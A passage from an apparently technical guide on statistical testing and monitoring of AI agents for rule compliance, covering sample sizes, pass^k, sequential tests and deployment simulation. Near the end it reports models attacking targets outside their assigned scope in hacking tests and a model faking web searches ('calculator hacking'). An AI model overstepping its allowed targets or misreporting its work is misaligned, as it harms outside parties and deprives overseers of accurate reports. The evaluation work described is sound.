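The rules have the same false-pass risk at the limit, but they differ greatly in how often they fail good agents. The 473-trial rule takes 174 more trials, but it cuts the chance of failing an agent with a 0.1% failure rate from 26% to 8%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies agents trained by trial and error in simulations, gives equivalent figures for a 5% limit at 90% confidence: 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

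The rule that allows one violation gives at least as strong a guarantee about the 1% limit as the rule that allows none, and it is slightly more likely to catch an agent with a 2% violation rate. Some managers will still object to passing an agent that has committed a violation. The retailer should investigate the violation even if the agent passes, and a single disclosure of personal data in a test may be reason enough to change the agent.

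### Setting two limits

Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US defence testers, recommends choosing two failure rates before designing a test, one at which a system should usually pass and a worse one at which it should usually fail. If the only requirement is a single limit of 1%, an agent just below it and one just above it have almost the same chance of passing, so a test that rejects the second 95% of the time also rejects the first about 95% of the time.

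In Truett's example, a system must fail at most 10% of the time, and the testers can run 50 tests. To keep the consumer's risk below 10%, they can allow only one failure. A supplier whose system fails 5% of the time has only a 27.9% chance of passing. Allowing two failures raises that chance to 54.1%, but also raises the consumer's risk to 11.2%.

Choosing two violation rates and a maximum risk for each turns the OC formula into a pair of equations for n and c, which NIST suggests solving by computer. Suppose the retailer wants an agent with a 0.1% violation rate to pass at least 95% of the time and one with a 1% rate to pass at most 5% of the time. The smallest test that meets both conditions has 628 trials and allows two violations.

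### Agents close to the limit

The number of trials needed rises steeply as the agent's true violation rate approaches the limit. Suppose the retailer keeps the 1% limit and the 5% false-pass risk, and wants its agent to have a 90% chance of passing. If the agent's true rate is 0.1%, 473 trials are enough. At 0.5% it needs about 2,550 trials, with up to 17 violations allowed, and at 0.9% it needs roughly 80,000. Improving the agent can therefore take much less work than proving that a mediocre one is acceptable.

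Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, found the same effect in a comparison between actions. Their subject is how an agent should recover from a failure partway through a task, for example by retrying, checking its work or handing over to another agent. They test each action repeatedly from the same saved state and certify one as best only if its observed success rate leads every other by more than

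2 √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

where m is the number of actions, n the number of runs of each, and δ the permitted risk of a wrong certificate. In simulations with known success rates, a true lead of 40 percentage points earned a certificate 40.5% of the time with 64 runs per action and 97.9% of the time with 128. A lead of 6 points earned one less than 0.1% of the time even with 512 runs. The procedure issued no wrong certificates, so its caution showed up entirely as a failure to decide.

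The gap follows from the formula. With three actions and a δ of 5%, an action needs an observed lead of about 27 points at 128 runs and 14 points at 512. A lead of 6 points would suffice only after about 2,660 runs of each action, because halving the lead quadruples the number of runs needed. Xu and colleagues conclude that certifying a best action at the leads of 5 to 10 points typical of such experiments would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action. Their result concerns which action is best, not whether an agent meets a limit, so the retailer can't use its numbers directly. It would be relevant to choosing between two versions of the refund agent.

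Comparing agents usually takes more trials than checking one agent against a limit. Kaur calculates that if one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has half that rate, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ruling out a rate of 1% for a single model takes 299 clean prompts. Measuring a rate precisely takes even more trials. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs with ordinary sampling, whereas about 300,000 clean trials would show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

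### pass@k and pass^k

Developers of agents usually report success rates instead of bounds on violations. Two of their measures look almost identical in print. For k independent attempts at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

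With k = 1 both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

The true s is unknown, so testers run the task n times, count the c successes, and consider every possible group of k runs from those n. The share of groups with at least one success estimates pass@k, and the share with only successes estimates pass^k:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

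*AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents with simulated users, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Every group of eight trials includes at least one success, so the estimated pass@8 is 100%. Only one of the 45 possible groups consists entirely of successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%.

*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to support that. If the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The estimate is unbiased, so it would average 16.8% over many ten-trial tests, but a single test can give only four results. With a true rate of 80%, the estimate would be 0% in about 32% of tests, 2.2% in about 30%, 20% in about 27% and 100% in about 11%.

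One remedy is to raise the observed rate s to the power k, which gives 16.8% in this example. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this estimate is too high on average, because lucky tests raise sᵏ by more than unlucky ones lower it. The better remedy is to make n much larger than k.

The gap between the two measures is large in practice. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, and ran each task 20 times. They reset the databases before every attempt so that a refund from one run could not affect the next. An attempt counted as a success only if programs found every required change in the databases and no wrong or additional ones.

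| Model | Single attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | – | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | – | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |

The Qwen model completed nearly nine in ten tasks at least once, but only about one in ten every time. Claude Opus 5's success rate also varied between tasks, since with a 66.5% chance on every task it would have succeeded in all 20 trials on only about 0.03% of them.

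### Why pass^k suits compliance better

Pass@k suits code generation because a programmer can throw away four failed drafts and keep the fifth, but the retailer can't withdraw an email that has disclosed a customer's address. On Rule C, an agent that omitted the notice in nine runs out of ten would still have a pass@10 of 65%, while its pass^10 would be practically zero.

Milletarì and Kundu's results show that pass@k can also fail to reflect an improvement in consistency. They compared a Qwen model before and after additional training on the tasks Li and colleagues built. The average single-attempt success rate rose in all five business areas, including from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support, but pass@20 barely changed. The training appears mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already complete sometimes, which is the kind of improvement a compliance team wants.

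Even so, the retailer cannot decide whether to pass the agent from pass^k alone, because the metric has no built-in passing threshold. An agent that breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs has a pass^8 of 99.2% and a pass^1000 of 36.8%, although its behavior is the same in both cases. Someone still has to choose k and a minimum score, which amounts to choosing an acceptable violation rate.

A perfect score doesn't prove that an agent never breaks the rule. If the agent keeps the rule in all 20 trials, its estimated pass^20 is 100%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, which makes the estimate look certain. But the violation rate could still be as high as 13.9%, according to the Clopper–Pearson bound.

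Averages of pass^k over many scenarios can also mislead. The two agents described earlier both break Rule B in 1% of cases, but the one that is equally likely to fail in any scenario has an average pass^100 of 37%, while the one that always fails in the same 1% of scenarios has an average of 99%. The retailer can use pass^k to find scenarios in which the agent behaves inconsistently, but should base the pass decision on an upper bound for the violation rate.

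### Who should choose the limit

Once someone has chosen the limit and the acceptable risks, the number of trials can be calculated. The limit depends on how much harm the retailer is prepared to cause or tolerate, which is not a statistical question. A developer has an interest in a lenient limit, and a tester may be tempted to choose one that fits the budget. The manager accountable for the rule should therefore set the limit before seeing any results, after consulting the people who understand the harm to customers.

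The tester's job is to tell that manager what each option would cost and which errors it would risk. Truett recommends giving leaders this comparison instead of reporting that the team followed the process and got an answer. Kaur wants developers to register their target rates and decision criteria before testing, and independent evaluators to assess whether the design can support the claim. Regulators could also make the risks visible. The US inspection regulation 7 CFR 42.140, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes the OC curve for every sampling plan it permits, so suppliers and buyers can look up how often a batch of a given quality will pass.

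To set a limit on the violation rate, the manager can start by dividing the number of violations the retailer could tolerate in a year by the number of cases it handles. If the retailer could put right 100 missing notices a year, a million cases imply a limit of 0.01%, and the zero-violation rule then requires 29,956 trials. A shop with 10,000 cases a year could tolerate the same 100 violations with a limit of 1%. *Scan the Skill* makes the related point that a bound on the failure rate of each action does not bound the total, which grows with every action the agent takes.

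But the limit cannot depend on volume alone, because a customer of the small shop would then face a hundred times the risk of missing the notice. The manager should also set an acceptable risk for one customer and use the stricter of the two limits.

The severity of a violation can change both the acceptable violation rate and the strength of evidence needed for a pass. A missing notice (Rule C) is usually easy to correct, while a disclosure of personal data (Rule B) may be impossible to reverse, so Rule B should have a much lower limit. *Scan the Skill* likewise sets a separate tolerable rate for each class of action. With a single limit for all violations, either a few serious violations could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones, or trivial rules would be held to a standard that only serious rules need.

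Kaur bases the strength of evidence required for a pass on the losses from a wrong decision. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe agent divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the agent is unsafe. Deploying has a lower expected loss than delaying once those odds fall below 1/L, so a clean result has to reduce them by a factor of more than L × O. If the loss from an unsafe deployment is 100 times the loss from a needless delay and the odds start even, L × O is 100.

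Suppose "unsafe" means a violation rate of 1% and "safe" means half that. Kaur's method then requires 915 clean trials to reduce the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of 100. The 299 clean trials required by the ordinary rule would reduce them by a factor of only about 4.5. The ordinary rule looks stronger than it is here because a safe agent would also fail it most of the time. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur's method requires 9,204 clean trials. The result depends heavily on the starting odds, which are often little more than a guess, but the manager has to say how bad a false pass would be to use the method.

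For the most serious rules, the limit can be too low to confirm with any practical number of trials. If the retailer could tolerate no more than one disclosure a year under Rule B, the limit would be one in a million, and the zero-violation rule would require almost 3 million clean trials, or about three years' worth of cases. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger test sets. For Rule B, that could be proof that the email tool rejects every unapproved address.

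## Stopping early, testing again and monitoring after release

The 299-trial rule limits the risk of a false pass to 5% only if the team uses it once. Suppose an agent breaks Rule C in 1% of runs, and the team repeats the test after each failure without changing anything. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team may do this in good faith if it blames a failure on a slow database, runs the test again and files only the last result. If the team instead restarts the count after every violation, the agent will complete 299 clean trials in a row after about 1,900 trials on average.

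The team can prevent this by dividing the 5% among its attempts in advance. If it allows itself ten attempts, each gets a risk of 0.5% and needs 528 clean trials. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can give the first attempt half of the 5%, the second half of what remains, and so on. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 clean trials, and the total risk stays below 5% however many attempts the team makes.

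Editing the agent between attempts does not reset the risk of it passing by chance, because the edit may have no effect. The team should also draw new scenarios each time, because a developer who adjusts a prompt until the agent handles 299 particular cases learns little about how it handles others.

Extending a disappointing test has a similar effect. Suppose a tester checks a growing set of trials against the pass rules for a 1% limit (no violations in 299 trials, at most one in 473, two in 628 or three in 773) and stops at the first pass. An agent with a 1% violation rate will then pass about 11% of the time, compared with 5% under any one rule alone.

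### Testing many controls at once

Suppose the retailer tests 20 controls separately, and the agent's violation rate is 1% on every one. The chance of at least one false pass is 64%. The retailer needs no correction if it releases the agent only when all 20 tests pass, because an agent over the limit on any rule has at most a 5% chance of passing that rule's test. But if an auditor will rely on each pass separately, the retailer can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement to 597 clean trials per control.

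Good agents often fail when they must pass every test. If violations of different rules are independent, an agent with a violation rate of 0.1% on each rule has a 41% chance of passing three 299-trial tests and a 0.25% chance of passing 20. A retailer with many controls therefore needs larger tests that allow a few violations.

Some corrections address the opposite error, which is failing a good agent by chance. Bhardwaj tests whether an agent has become worse in any of many scenarios, and uses the Holm–Bonferroni method to limit false alarms. With 50 scenarios tested at the 5% level, an unchanged agent would trigger at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Holm–Bonferroni requires the strongest result to reach 0.1% significance, and relaxes the standard slightly for each one after it. This also makes real deterioration harder to detect. Audits that search for unknown problems often use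 a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this standard to automated searches for bad behaviour in models.

### Wald's sequential test

A tester who wants to stop early can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 for this purpose. The tester chooses a good violation rate and a bad one, here 0.1% and 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of error at each. The test keeps a running score, the logarithm of how many times more probable the results so far are at the bad rate than at the good one.

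1. Start the score at zero.
2. After a clean run, add ln(0.99/0.999), which is −0.00905.
3. After a violation, add ln(0.01/0.001), which is +2.303.
4. Pass the agent if the score falls to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944. Fail it if the score rises to +2.944. Otherwise, run another trial.

An agent with no violations passes after 2.944/0.00905, or 326, clean runs. Each violation costs 2.303/0.00905, or about 254, further clean runs.

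| Violations so far | Fails if the latest came within | Passes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 326 clean runs |
| 1 | – | 580 clean runs |
| 2 | 183 clean runs | 835 clean runs |
| 3 | 437 clean runs | 1,089 clean runs |

The test takes about 415 trials on average for an agent with a 0.1% violation rate and about 250 for one with a 1% rate. The smallest fixed-length test with the same two rates and error risks takes 628 trials. The test takes longest for agents with rates between these two, and an agent with a 0.4% rate passes about half the time. The test has no maximum length, so a tester with a limited budget may run out of trials before reaching a verdict. Wald's boundaries are close approximations, and the actual false-pass risk here is about 5.1%.

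### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Wald's test requires the tester to keep going until the score reaches a boundary. Newer methods, based on e-values, let the tester stop at any time and for any reason. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a tester starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent's violation rate is at least 1%. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and each violation cuts it to a tenth. If the hypothesis is true, the tester cannot expect to make a profit, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the total after every run and pass the agent when it reaches £20. This takes 332 runs if all are clean, 33 more than the fixed rule requires,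 but the tester can pause when the testing budget runs out and resume next month without losing any evidence.

The 299-trial rule is a riskier version of the same bet because it stakes all the money on each run being clean. It reaches £20 after 299 clean runs but loses everything at the first violation. A team that repeats the test after that starts with a new £1. If it had instead divided the original £1 among ten attempts, each 10p would have needed 528 clean runs to become £20.

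*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. The method tests whether any group making up at least 5% of cases performs below a threshold. In a simulation where a model did badly on chemistry questions, an auditor who knew where to look could prove the fault with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often missed the fault and passed the model. These passes were statistically correct, because a pass meant only that the auditor's search had found nothing. The retailer also needs a random sample to estimate the average violation rate, because cases chosen for their difficulty are not representative.

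### AgentAssay's three verdicts

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* passes an agent if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold, fails it if the whole interval is below the threshold, and otherwise returns an inconclusive result. With a threshold of 85% and an observed success rate of 90%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. However, a tester who keeps adding trials and recalculating an ordinary interval is extending the test, so the extra trials need a sequential rule.

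*AgentAssay* sends inconclusive results to a person, who may still release the agent. A retailer that releases an agent after an inconclusive result should record that a named manager accepted the risk, because the agent has not passed.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and coding), at a cost of $227. Sequential testing needed 22 trials where the fixed test used 100, or 78% fewer. But every run in this comparison succeeded, so the sequential test stopped at the same point every time and there was no drop in the success rate to detect. The comparison therefore shows how quickly the test passes an agent that never fails, but leaves untested how well it detects an agent that has become worse. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately introduced faults. Twenty-two trials without a violation would also be far too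 few for the refund agent, because its violation rate could still be as high as 12.7%.

*AgentAssay* also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers describing its tool use, length, cost and similar features. Tests on these fingerprints indicated behavioural changes 86% of the time, although the success rate did not change. A changed fingerprint is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the agent broke a rule. Bhardwaj reports a 100% saving from analysing stored logs, but this analysis alone cannot show whether a new version is worse, because the new version has not yet produced any logs.

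### Flagging a run before it ends

Sequential tests can also be applied to the steps of a single run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a judge that scores the run after each action. Using past runs with known outcomes, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. It flags the run when this ratio crosses a threshold, which is set to keep the share of successful runs wrongly flagged below a chosen level.

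The method was tested with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. On one set, with the false alarm rate limited to 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. The judge's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly flagged 60% of successful ones. On one set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early cut token use by 16% but lowered the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%.

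The method would be harder to use for rare violations. It needs examples of failing runs, and a few hundred runs of an agent with a 0.1% violation rate may include none. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt about 10,000 compliant refund cases a year to catch at most 1,000 violations. The score also comes after the action, so an email that breaks Rule B would already have been sent.

### Changes that end a pass

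An agent with a new model, prompt or tool is a different agent and needs to pass the test itself. A change in the mix of cases can also invalidate an earlier pass, because it can raise the violation rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent breaks Rule C in 2% of Spanish cases and 0.05% of all others. If the share of Spanish cases grows from 2% to 10%, the overall violation rate rises from about 0.09% to about 0.25%.

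| Change | What the earlier evidence can still do |
|---|---|
| New model or reworded prompt | Serve as a baseline for comparison; the agent needs a new test |
| Stricter block that ends the run | Show the effect of the block, if the logs are detailed enough |
| Stricter block that lets the agent try again | Cover each run up to the first refusal; the rest needs new runs |
| New mix of familiar cases | Supply a rate for each type of case, to combine using the new shares |
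| New type of case | Nothing about the new type |

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far old logs can be used to assess the risk of a changed agent. After a model change, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the log could not be used to determine its risk. They also tested two stricter blocks that refused risky commands from a coding agent and let it try again. A log of 7,200 runs contained no refusals, so they could not use it to tell whether either block kept the rate of harm below 25%. They then restored saved copies of the system and reran only the runs that each block would have interrupted. Based on these reruns, they rejected one block and approved the other, and a live test led to the same decisions. The reruns used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide.

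The logs have to record when each harm occurred. In one experiment, a log with these times supported an upper bound of 6.4% on harm under a block that ends the run, compared with a looser 15.9% without them. Replaying old logs also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the change. When the prompt announced a block, the agent abandoned tasks more often than the old logs predicted. Models that recognise tests raise a related problem.

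Bhardwaj suggests starting a new sequential test with credit for earlier results, provided the success rate has changed by no more than half the drop the test is meant to detect. After a model change, nobody knows whether it has without running the test. Rerunning the earlier scenarios is safer than reusing their results. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and a new set of different ones. It also recommends measuring how often the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from paying a refund to escalating the case. This measure shows which cases to inspect but misses changes in wording, such as a notice that no longer explains the customer's rights.

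The retailer may not know that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 model services checked hourly for more than four months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent when its provider releases a new model version and reinstating it only after revalidation. In the meantime, a retailer that depends on the agent would need staff or an older approved version to take over.

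### Monitoring for a rise in the violation rate

Live cases can reveal changes that nobody announced. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change. A standard method, the cumulative sum that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, reuses Wald's score. It adds 2.303 for each violation and subtracts 0.00905 for each clean case. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of clean cases cannot hide a new problem. The method raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level b.

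While the violation rate stays at 0.1%, the average gap between false alarms is at least eᵇ cases. Setting b at 13.8 therefore limits false alarms to an average of about one per million cases, or one a year. If the rate jumps to 1%, the total rises by an average of 0.0141 per case and reaches 13.8 after about 1,000 cases. The retailer handles about 2,740 cases a day, so the alarm comes after roughly nine hours and ten violations.

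Smaller rises take much longer to detect. So does any rise if the retailer checks only a sample, as it might if people have to judge the wording of each notice. These estimates use a monitor tuned to each rise and allow about one false alarm a year:

| Rise from 0.1% to | Every case checked | 1% of cases checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 hours | 24 days |
| 0.5% | 30 hours | 12 weeks |
| 0.2% | just under 2 weeks | over 2 years |

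In the 24 days before the alarm in the first row, about 650 customers would not receive their notice. Having a model judge every case and people check some of its decisions can shorten the delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines model and human labels this way, and its alarms came sooner while false alarms stayed below the target.

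But the judge can change too. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. Since the cases and labels stay the same, a shift in the scores points to the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method identified the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. Li also found that monitoring the overall average never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while monitoring each topic separately did. The retailer should likewise have a separate monitor for Spanish cases and for any other group with a higher violation rate.

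Xie notes that the old statistical guarantees may no longer hold after an alarm, and recommends responses such as human review, a fallback system or suspension of the affected feature. For Rule C, the retailer could stop the agent from closing cases and have staff send the notices while it retests the agent.

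## Why clean trials can overstate the evidence

After 1,000 clean trials, the retailer can say at 95% confidence that its agent's violation rate is below 0.3%. This holds only if the trials are independent, the test scenarios come from the same mix as the real cases, and the scoring catches every violation. If any of these conditions isn't met, the true rate can be several times higher than 0.3%.

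### Repeated runs of one scenario

Suppose the tester writes 50 scenarios and runs each one 20 times. If the agent sends the notice in the first run of a scenario, it will probably send it in the other 19 too, so those repeats add less information than 19 new scenarios would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the same number of observations were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. If every scenario has m runs,

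design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios. With qₛ again as the violation rate in scenario s and wₛ as its share of real cases,

r = Σ wₛ(qₛ − p)² / p(1 − p)

The value of r is 0 if the agent is equally likely to fail in every scenario, and 1 if it always fails in some and never in the rest. Each run has variance p(1 − p), and any two runs of the same scenario have covariance r × p(1 − p). The total over m runs of the same scenario includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent runs. This factor is the design effect.

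With 20 runs per scenario and an r of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 1,000 trials therefore estimate the violation rate about as precisely as 149 independent ones.

Kaur warns against putting the 149 into a Clopper–Pearson formula, because the design effect describes variance and 149 is not a real count of trials. A beta-binomial model works better. It assumes that violation rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, and gives the probability that all the trials are clean. With an r of 0.3, it gives an upper bound of 1.0% for the 50 scenarios, whereas 149 independent clean trials would give 2.0%. Both are far above 0.3%. The table shows how the bound changes when the tester divides 1,000 clean trials differently.

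| Scenarios × runs of each | Equivalent independent trials, r = 0.3 | 95% upper bound, r = 0.3 | 95% upper bound, any r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 500 × 2 | 769 | 0.35% | 0.60% |
| 200 × 5 | 455 | 0.49% | 1.5% |
| 100 × 10 | 270 | 0.69% | 3.0% |
| 50 × 20 | 149 | 1.0% | 5.8% |

The last column matters because the tester cannot estimate r from clean trials. If no run breaks the rule, the results don't vary between or within scenarios, and the formula for r becomes zero divided by zero. The tester can either assume a value for r and defend it, or count only one run of each scenario, which gives the last column. That bound is valid for every r because extra runs of a scenario never make a bad agent more likely to finish without a violation.

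Measurements of r on other tasks vary too much to settle the matter. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports only 0.077 for an experiment on agents' stored memories, with 36 facts and ten runs on each. All these values are for fairly common outcomes, and r may be quite different for a rare violation.

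Even at a correlation of 0.077, the design effect was 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164. The design effect can be a rough correction. In the same experiment, an interval based on it included zero, but an interval from resampling whole facts did not. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* relies on the resampling, which follows the statistic that the experiment computed. Resampling doesn't help after a clean test, though, because every resample is clean too.

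### More scenarios and fewer repeats

For a fixed number of runs, new scenarios nearly always improve an estimate more than repeats do. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of an average score as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B

where n is the number of tasks, B the total number of runs, σ_b² the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance within a task. Once the budget has fixed B, only a larger n can reduce the total. In their example, the budget is 400 runs and the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

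A second run of each scenario can still be worth its cost, because it shows whether the agent behaves consistently.

New scenarios that share a template are not fully independent either. If the tester generates 1,000 scenarios from 40 templates, 25 from each, and the correlation r between outcomes within a template is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the trials provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. A random sample of real cases is a better source, although it can still miss failures concentrated on a few inputs.

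The test report should also use the same unit for its violations and its trials. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. These figures support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. They do not give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

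### NIST's statistical models

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which treats this problem more generally. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. For the refund agent, 1,000 clean trials on 50 scenarios support a bound of 0.3% on the average violation rate in those 50 scenarios, but not on the rate across the million cases that customers will bring.

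The NIST team recommends generalized linear mixed models, which statisticians already use in other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer to question s are μ + uₛ, where μ reflects the model's ability and uₛ reflects how easy the question is. The analysis treats the uₛ as random draws from a wider population and estimates their spread, which shows how much of the variation lies between questions.

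Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. As expected, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions.

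NIST's *New Report* describes two kinds of task on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to get the same result each time they repeated a question, but some questions were much harder than others. On logic puzzles, the questions differed less in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one. A compliance test would need more scenarios if its results resembled those for the word problems, while repeated runs would be more useful if they resembled those for the logic puzzles.

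These models can't estimate how much violation rates vary between scenarios without some failures in the data, so after a clean test the tester still has to assume how much they vary.

### Test cases that differ from real ones

Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of cases places no upper limit on the harm rate in another, unless the tester can justify an assumption linking the two. Suppose the retailer's scenarios represent 95% of its real cases but leave out the 5% in which customers attach photographs. After 1,000 clean, independent trials, the violation rate in the covered cases could still be up to 0.3%, and the agent might break the rule every time it sees a photograph, so the overall bound is 5.3%.

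Public test sets can differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble deliberate attacks, which the sample of real queries does not represent.

Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show that results can depend heavily on the scenario. In the first, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking challenges and planted a vulnerable service outside the assigned target. Astra never attacked the planted service, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs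 when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks in the first test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

### Replaying real conversations

The obvious remedy is to build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation:

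1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it appears. This rate is the forecast.
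5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of unsafe content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and nine concerned honesty and alignment, such as lying about tool results or claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

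OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median forecast error as a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were roughly ten times larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

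Forecasts that are too low are a bigger concern for compliance teams than forecasts that are too high, because they can lead to a false pass. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours. If the retailer's own forecasts had similar errors, a forecast of 0.05% would be weak evidence that the agent meets a limit of 0.1%.

The method was better at predicting large changes. For kinds of unsafe content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But overall it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. For calculator hacking, that assumption would have been wrong by a factor of about three, far less than the simulation's error.

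To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The simulated and real rates should then match, so any gap comes from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to changes in what users asked.

According to OpenAI, the method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. It therefore cannot test a limit of one Rule B violation in a million cases. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so to test Rule C, the retailer would have to simulate each case until it closes. The study also excluded conversations with attached files.

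### Simulated tools and public conversations

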